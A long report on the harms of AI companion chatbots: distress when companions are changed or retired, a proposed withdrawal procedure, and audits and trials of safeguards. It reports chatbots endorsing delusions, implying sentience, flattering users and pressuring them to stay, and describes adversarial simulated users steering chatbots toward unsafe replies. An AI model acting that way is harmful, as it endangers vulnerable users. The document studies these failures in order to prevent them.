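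Users can feel distress even when they choose to end access themselves. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married father who played a prince in a chat app, with a female knight as his protector. He deleted the app because it was taking over his thoughts, and then felt empty, although he knew the knight was "just lines of code". Across about 800 posts, however, people who had decided to leave generally showed more closure than people whose companions had been changed by a company. Those who chose to leave may have been readier to do so, so the difference doesn't prove that having the choice helped.

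People who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to repair the companion. One person repeatedly loaded old conversations and letters into a new chat, watched the character fail again, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". People who thought the loss was final more often reflected on it and moved on.

### When Replika's companions turned cold

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika removed erotic role play for users worldwide without warning. Users whose companions had sent them flirtatious messages now got the reply "let's change the subject".

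De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the update. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. People also posted about four times as often, so the number of such posts rose from one every eight days to more than two a day. The share of negative posts also rose, but it did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update.

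The automatic counts may be too high. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly described mental health struggles. But 32 of those 34 linked the struggles to changes in Replika, which is stronger evidence than a word count that the update was responsible. Seven weeks after the change, the company let people who had signed up before February 2023 return to the earlier version.

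### Comparing 19 disruptions

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 cases since 2023 in which a company altered, restricted or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship. Safety or legal compliance was a reason in 15 cases, and commercial or organisational circumstances in 11. The company did not give users adequate notice in 20 cases, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to save conversations or temporary access to the old version.

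For 19 of the cases, the researchers compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before the change with posts from the two weeks after it began. They adjusted for trends in three communities that the changes did not directly affect. The odds that a post expressed distress rose by about 10% for anxiety and about 6% for stress. The odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 25%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%.

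Suicidal expression and loneliness rose more when the change removed something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or intimate role play. When the company gave no practical help, the increase in the odds of loneliness was 49% larger, with an interval from 7% to 108%. The researchers counted refunds, exported conversations, temporary access and mental health resources all as help, so it is unclear which of them matters.

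The study could exaggerate the harm. The researchers included changes that didn't completely cut off access only if users had visibly objected, which leaves out updates that bothered nobody. Their classifiers also relied on words and short phrases, so they could have mistaken a post about a company "killing" a companion for one about suicide. The rise in stress was fading at a rate that would have erased it in about 15 days, although that estimate is also uncertain.

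### Two attempts to retire GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the old model to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users protested, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It later acknowledged that some people had needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. According to Do and colleagues' summary, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found both practical dependence on the model and attachment to it as a companion in the backlash.

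In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could reroute sensitive conversations to another model. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that some users of AI companions described their partners as "trapped behind the Safety Layer". Users who saw a change as trapping their partner typically asked how to get round it. Rerouting can therefore protect some users but lead others to look for ways to avoid it.

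OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of its second attempt to retire GPT-4o, announcing it on 29 January 2026 and completing it on 13 February. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6,270 accounts, and used a language model to sort them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Only about 2% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Posting rose quickly after the announcement and peaked around the retirement, so the notice did not prevent an outcry. The sample includes only people who used a protest hashtag, so it does not show how users who stayed silent felt.

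It is also unclear whether the newer models were less caring. Users called them "cold" and "robotic", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) set out to test that claim and, as its title indicates, disputes it. People can also perceive a change when no new version has appeared. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a community for people with AI partners, 22% of discussions about models concerned a companion's personality drifting within the same version.

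Users' distress at losing GPT-4o does not show that OpenAI should have kept it. Most of the conversations in the logs of the 19 harmed users were with that model. Someone can feel worse for two weeks after losing a sycophantic companion and be better off six months later. No published study appears to have followed attached users long enough to find out whether this happens.

### Character.AI's withdrawal from under-18s

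Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from under-18s in stages, after legal and regulatory pressure that followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user. It limited them to two hours a day from 29 October 2025 and reduced the limit to zero by 25 November.

This was more gradual than Replika's change, but the heaviest users, who were probably among the most attached, had the most abrupt start. A teenager who chatted for six hours a day lost four of them at once. If the limit then fell evenly over the 27 days, one who chatted for half an hour a day would have been unaffected for almost three weeks, then lost that half hour over the last week.

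Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban much needed, but report that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". There appear to be no published figures on how many under-18s stopped chatting, passed as adults or moved to another app. Namvarpour and colleagues collected accounts that suggest ways around such a ban, though not all of them concern this one. One user copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters, and another built a replacement platform because waiting for access was intolerable. Do and colleagues describe a study of 58 users of the companion app Soulmate, many of whom tried to recreate their companions elsewhere after it closed in 2023. A ban can therefore move some teenagers to services with weaker safeguards, while the company that imposed it would record only that they had left.

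Adults can also lose a companion when a company fails or is sold. A new owner may change the characters, models or prices, and users may not know who will hold their private conversations. A company that has run out of money will struggle to pay for closing the service carefully, so a deployer should set aside funds for this while it is solvent.

### A procedure for planned withdrawal

Psychotherapists usually plan the end of therapy with the client. They agree on a date, often space out the last sessions, review what has changed and arrange further help if the client needs it. Companion apps rarely have an expected end, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) hypothesizes that this absence is itself harmful. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no major companion platform that had deliberately designed an ending.

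The procedure below adapts the therapist's approach. Its times are illustrative, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Suppose a deployer decides to retire the persona that the woman going through a divorce writes to for 90 minutes every night.

| Step | What happens for the woman | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Six weeks ahead, the app tells her the final date. | Some evidence: a warning reduced feelings of loss in one experiment. The six weeks are a guess. |
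| Stated reason | The message explains why the persona is ending and that the decision is final. | Suggested by Reddit posts; also borrowed from therapy |
| Gradual reduction | Her nightly limit falls by 15 minutes a week, starting from her own usual 90. | Borrowed from therapy; untested |
| Export | She can download her conversations in a format that any computer can open. | Indirect evidence: loneliness rose less where companies gave some practical help. Export alone is untested. |
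| Human support | If the deployer has flagged her as at risk, a trained person offers to talk and helps her find other support before the last week. | Borrowed from therapy; untested |
| Follow-up | If she agrees, the same person contacts her after a week, a month and three months. | Borrowed from therapy; untested |

Advance notice has the best support, though the evidence is modest. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, warning people before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced feelings of loss compared with a sudden stop, particularly in people who were more attached. The effect may differ when people lose a companion after months. In the Reddit comparison, poor communication was not clearly linked to a larger immediate rise in distress, but expressions of depression then followed a worse course over the two weeks.

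The deployer should settle whether the decision is final before announcing anything. OpenAI and Replika both restored what they had removed after users objected. That relieved many people, but it also gave them reason to hope that the next removal could be undone, and that hope can keep someone trying to repair a companion. If the deployer is willing to offer temporary access to the old version, it should do so from the start, with an end date.

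Starting the reduction from each person's usual level of use avoids the sudden drop that Character.AI's heaviest users faced. The woman should also be free to stop sooner, and the deployer should suspend the reduction if she may be in danger. The persona must not pressure her to stay, as some companions did according to Chen and Hiniker's interviews.

An exported conversation can preserve a memory or inform a doctor, but a user could also use it to rebuild the persona on another service and start a cycle of failed attempts to fix it. The deployer should still offer export, because people who want their conversations will otherwise copy them by hand. It doesn't have to supply a ready-made character file for another app.

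When children lose access to a chatbot, their parents need support too. Embodied, which made the Moxie companion robot for children aged five to ten, shut down when a funding round fell through. It gave notice and released software intended to preserve the robot's basic functions, but families still had to handle the technical work and their children's distress. A deployer in this position could at least give parents a simple explanation to read to their child and someone to call.

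When a chatbot is encouraging suicide or endorsing delusions, the deployer should correct its replies at once, even if it would otherwise wait six weeks to make changes. It should also offer human support the same day and keep the user's access and history if it can do so safely. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o's replies quickly in April 2025, rolling back an excessively flattering update within days while keeping the model available.

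Follow-up has to continue after the difficult first fortnight, because people who stop may start again. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) grouped posts from two Reddit communities by theme, and about 13% concerned relapse, recovery and support. The share is probably higher among people trying to quit chatbots, because one of the communities mostly discusses the wider dangers of AI. At the one-month and three-month contacts, the deployer's staff should ask the woman how she is sleeping, whom she talks to now, and whether she has moved to another chatbot.

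## Testing safeguards before and after release

Researchers have tested few of the safeguards described so far on real users. Before release, a deployer can test its chatbot with simulated users, which exposes faults without putting anyone at risk. After release, it can compare randomly chosen groups of real users with and without a safeguard, which is the most reliable way to learn whether the safeguard leaves people better off.

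### An audit with 30 simulated users

In a simulated-user test, one language model plays a person with a particular problem and aim, the chatbot under test replies, and another model scores the replies. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues describe one such audit, SIM-VAIL, in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (first appeared February 2026).

Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, winning approval for a risky plan or becoming close to the chatbot. This made 30 profiles, each of which talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations in all.

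Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was told to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards an unsafe reply, without directly asking for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation ended when Claude judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns. Other copies of Claude then scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 10 on 13 measures, including an overall rating of how concerning it was.

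The chatbots' replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. The increase also came earlier and faster when users wanted to depend on the chatbot or glorify their condition. Some chatbots gave concerning replies almost immediately and continued to do so, while others worsened gradually or recovered. Replies to simulated healthy adults with the same six aims were much less concerning.

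The simulated user kept pushing, so the rise doesn't show that length alone makes a chatbot less safe. When the researchers replaced the user's message just before the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one, the chatbot's reply became far less concerning. In another experiment, they kept the user's message but replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one. Its later replies were less concerning for at least five turns, but only by about 0.4 points on average, so a deployer can't rely on a single correction.

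Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average concern score, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude's lead is less certain than it looks, because Claude also played the users. When GPT-5 was both user and judge, Claude's score nearly doubled to 1.90, and the researchers don't report the other chatbots' scores in that setup. The choice of judge probably mattered less, since an OpenAI model that rescored all 810 conversations largely agreed with the original scores.

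The clinical validation is also weaker than the title suggests. Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of exchanges, and their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated scores and 0.41 with one another. The automated scores therefore matched a doctor's ratings about as well as another doctor's did, but the doctors often disagreed. None of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team, who scored a third of the conversations, agreed more closely with the automated scores.

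### Tests with longer conversations

Ten turns is short compared with the 60 messages the woman going through a divorce sent on one Sunday. *DelusionEval* instead has models continue real conversations from people who reported harm. The table shows how often replies contained each of four behaviours, tested on excerpts chosen for that behaviour. Lower is better in every column except the last.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
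|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |

The original replies are a misleading baseline because Moore and colleagues chose excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, but it did much better when the researchers ran it again. Its new scores are a fairer baseline, and compared with them GPT-5.4 did much better, while Grok 4.20 did worse on three of the four measures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

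A model can also look safe while doing little to protect users. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B endorsed delusions in only 9.0% of replies but discouraged self-harm in just 5.7%. A test therefore has to score protective replies as well as harmful ones.

In the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, longer conversation histories tended to make the less safe models worse but prompted the safer ones to intervene more strongly. A short test could therefore understate the difference between two models.

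Cost is a poor excuse for skipping such tests. Running *DelusionEval* once on one model cost between $34 and $228, including grading. A court weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk would probably consider that a light burden, even for a small company.

In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) present a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, using 100 simulated users, ten of whom are not at risk. They recommend two conversations of up to 30 turns with each user. A judge works through a flowchart of mostly yes-or-no questions, so a developer can see which step the chatbot missed, such as asking whether the user is in immediate danger.

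Even if a chatbot passes all *n* tests, its true failure rate on such conversations could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the 180 conversations with at-risk users, that is 1.7%. If that rate applied to the 1.2 million people a week whom OpenAI estimated to show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the chatbot would fail about 20,000 of them each week.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

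Language models tend to be unusually considerate when they simulate users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones and found that the simulated ones wrote too much, gave more specific information and were uniformly polite, which created an "easy mode" for the chatbots being tested. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing tasks.

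Neither study concerned mental health, but Belli and colleagues had similar trouble. Their early simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers had to tell them to write more like the people they were playing and to leave if the conversation stopped being useful. A real person might write "cant sleep again" at 2 am, ignore the chatbot's question and return three days later about something else.

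SIM-VAIL's simulated users deliberately push the chatbot towards failure. Adversarial simulators like these can make a chatbot look too dangerous, while cooperative ones can make it look too safe, so neither kind can estimate how often real users come to harm.

Testing safeguards after release requires examining real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) did so for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. In published tests on suicide and self-harm, between 0.4% and 11% of Ash's replies counted as failures. But in 20,000 real conversations, clinicians confirmed only three cases where Ash offered no crisis resources after a mention of self-injury, and none after a mention of suicide risk.

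These numbers don't measure the same thing. The 11% failure rate includes every direct answer to a question about suicide, even when the question was low-risk and a direct answer may have been appropriate. The researchers also ran the tests without Ash's separate safety classifier, which was active in the real conversations. Clinicians read only conversations that an AI judge had flagged and the classifier had missed, so the three cases exclude any that both missed. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A deployer could still copy the method, including opt-in consent, and add a random sample of unflagged conversations.

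### Testing the product that people use

Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets software connect to the model directly instead of through the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked whether this affects the results. They ran 56 simulated 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half by pasting messages into ChatGPT by hand.

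GPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as in ChatGPT, and referred users to help only a fortieth as often. GPT-5 behaved worse in ChatGPT, though the difference was smaller. When researchers retested the same API model two months later, the results reversed. A deployer therefore needs to test its finished product and repeat the tests after every update, including a supplier's unannounced updates.

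Later versions of a model can also perform worse than earlier ones, as some of OpenAI's did. In Anthropic's tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm, appropriate responses rose from 56% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 86% with Opus 4.5. But in June 2026 Anthropic reported some regressions on these subjects in two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It largely fixed them by changing the instructions its Claude app gives the model. A company that licenses the model for another app writes its own instructions, so it might not get the fix.

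These tests also don't measure most of the safeguards in question. *VERA-MH* scores only the text of the replies, not pop-ups, timers or referrals to human staff, and treats every conversation as independent. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing cumulative exposure by using simulated therapy patients whose thoughts and feelings change. A deployer could go further by giving a simulated user an ordinary account, with memory, reminders and crisis banners switched on, and having it return every night for six simulated weeks.

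### A staged rollout with a comparison group

Suppose a deployer wants to test the 15-minute pause after two hours of use. It could release the pause in stages:

1. Staff use test accounts to confirm that the pause gives way in a crisis.
2. One per cent of adult users get the pause for two weeks, mainly to reveal faults.
3. In a three-month trial, the software randomly assigns each new user who reaches two hours to a reminder alone or a reminder followed by the pause.
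4. If the pause helps, everyone gets it except a small random group, which keeps the reminder alone for a few more months to show whether the benefit lasts.

The deployer should randomly assign people, rather than conversations, to a version of the chatbot. If a user got a pause on Monday but not on Tuesday, nobody could tell which version had affected their sleep that week.

Assigning people only when they first reach two hours also means the trial needs far fewer participants. If one user in ten ever stays that long, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations on those users averages only 0.005 across all users, and detecting it would take 100 times as many participants.

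### Measuring whether users are better off

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | A short validated questionnaire at the start, after one month and after three | People who feel worst may not reply |
| Sleep | Questions about usual bedtime and hours slept | The time of the last message is not a bedtime |
| Time with people | A question about evenings spent with friends or family in the past week | Some people already had nobody to see |
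| Crisis events | Flags that a reviewer has confirmed, and questions about emergency care | Users who fear an alert may stop mentioning suicide |
| Moves to other apps | A question about which chatbots the person used in the past week | People may not want to admit using another app |

Minutes of use would be much easier to collect, but they are a poor measure of success. If the pause cuts the woman's use from 90 minutes a night to 45, the deployer can't tell from that alone whether she is asleep, lying awake with nobody to talk to, or using another app that never interrupts her. Akpinar and colleagues warn that blunt restrictions can drive people to less restrictive platforms. Longer use doesn't show success either, since people can want a chatbot more while enjoying it less.

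Mitchell and colleagues caution that a model's estimates of wellbeing from users' messages can be poor approximations unless researchers have properly validated them. In this trial the estimates would also be biased, because the pause changes how much people write and perhaps what they write about. Deployers could use questionnaires instead, but people who know they are in a study may behave differently.

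The deployer should keep surveying people who leave the app and count them in their original group. Otherwise, if the pause drives away the unhappiest users, average wellbeing among those who remain will rise. The deployer should also name one main outcome before the trial starts. If a useless safeguard is tested on five independent outcomes at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one will look significant is about 23%.

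### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no effect. For an average such as a wellbeing score, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.05, *n* is about 6,300. That is a small effect, close to the 0.06 difference in emotional health between personal and policy conversations in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

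For an event that happens to a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of the other, the number is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If a safeguard cut the share of users with signs of suicidal planning by a fifth, from 0.15% to 0.12%, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect the change. The table lists some further complications.

| What the trial has to detect | People per group |
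|---|---|
| A change of 0.05 standard deviations in wellbeing | 6,300 |
| The same, if 63% of people drop out | 17,000 |
| A fall from 0.15% to 0.12% in a crisis sign, measured perfectly | 235,000 |
| The same, using flags confirmed by a second check | 420,000 |
| The same, using unconfirmed flags | 2.4 million |
| A fall of a fifth in suicide deaths, from 9 per 100,000 a year | 3.9 million, followed for a year |

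The dropout rate comes from Zhang and colleagues' year-long survey of Character.AI users. The two rows on flags use the accuracy of the detector and second check from the earlier worked example. False alarms appear in both groups and make the difference between them harder to detect, so a trial that uses a cheap detector must be about ten times as large.

A companion app with 100,000 users could test whether a pause affects wellbeing, provided enough of them reached two hours. Even if it enrolled everyone, it would have too few users to test whether the pause prevents crises. Only the largest deployers have enough users for that, and perhaps only a handful of companies in the world have enough to test whether it prevents deaths. Smaller deployers could combine their results if they tested the same safeguard and defined a crisis the same way.

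### Protecting people in the trial

The comparison group must keep all existing crisis support, including detection, crisis lines and human review. In the example, both groups get this support and only the pause differs. If a deployer already has good evidence that a safeguard prevents deaths, it should not withhold the safeguard for a trial, but it can still compare two versions. If it cannot release the safeguard to everyone at once, it can randomise the order in which people receive it.

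An ethics committee from outside the company should approve the trial plan, and users should agree to take part. A line in the terms of service is not meaningful consent to an experiment on distressed people. Companies may see such trials as ordinary product development. Microsoft classified the doctors' ratings for SIM-VAIL that way, so they did not count as research on human subjects. That classification is reasonable for doctors reading transcripts, but not for a trial that could leave someone with no one to talk to in the middle of the night.

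The plan should also state in advance what would end the trial early. A small independent group should see the results as they come in and have the authority to stop the trial. One confirmed case in which the pause cut off someone in crisis should suspend the pause for everyone until engineers find the fault, because a single case is enough to show, without a statistical test, that the exemption for people in crisis is broken.

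To detect less obvious harm, the monitors need a rule for comparing the groups. If they check five times and use the ordinary 5% threshold each time, the chance of a false alarm at some point rises to about 14%. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. The monitors could reasonably accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than to declare success, because ending a useful pause early is less harmful than continuing a dangerous one.

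### Outside access and reports of harm

A company that designs, runs and interprets its own trial has an interest in the result. It should publish the plan beforehand, publish the findings whatever they are, and let independent researchers reanalyse the data in a secure system, with names and messages removed. Researchers also need to be able to simulate a crisis on the real product without the company suspending their accounts. They need a dated record of changes to the model and its instructions too, because without it nobody could explain a reversal like the one Kirgis and colleagues found.

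Trials will still miss the rarest harms. Suppose a chatbot design causes a breakdown in one user in 100,000. A company with 50,000 users has about a 61% chance of seeing no cases, and would probably attribute a single case to bad luck. Twenty such companies would expect ten cases between them, enough for someone reading all the reports to notice a pattern.

Medicine monitors the safety of treatments through adverse-event reporting. An adverse event is any harm that follows a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. In the United States, drug companies generally have 15 days to report serious, unexpected ones. A similar system for chatbots could cover deaths, suicide attempts, psychiatric admissions and violence after heavy or intense use. Users, families and doctors should be able to report directly, because a company often won't know that a user has gone to hospital.

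Each report should record the model version, the safeguards that were active, the person's recent exposure, and other possible causes such as drugs or lost sleep. The body that collects the reports would need to merge duplicates, since a hospital and a family may describe the same case. It would also need to know how many people used each product, because ten reports is a much higher rate for an app with 50,000 users than for one with 800 million. Reporting should not count as an admission of fault, or company lawyers will have a reason to keep the reports few and vague.
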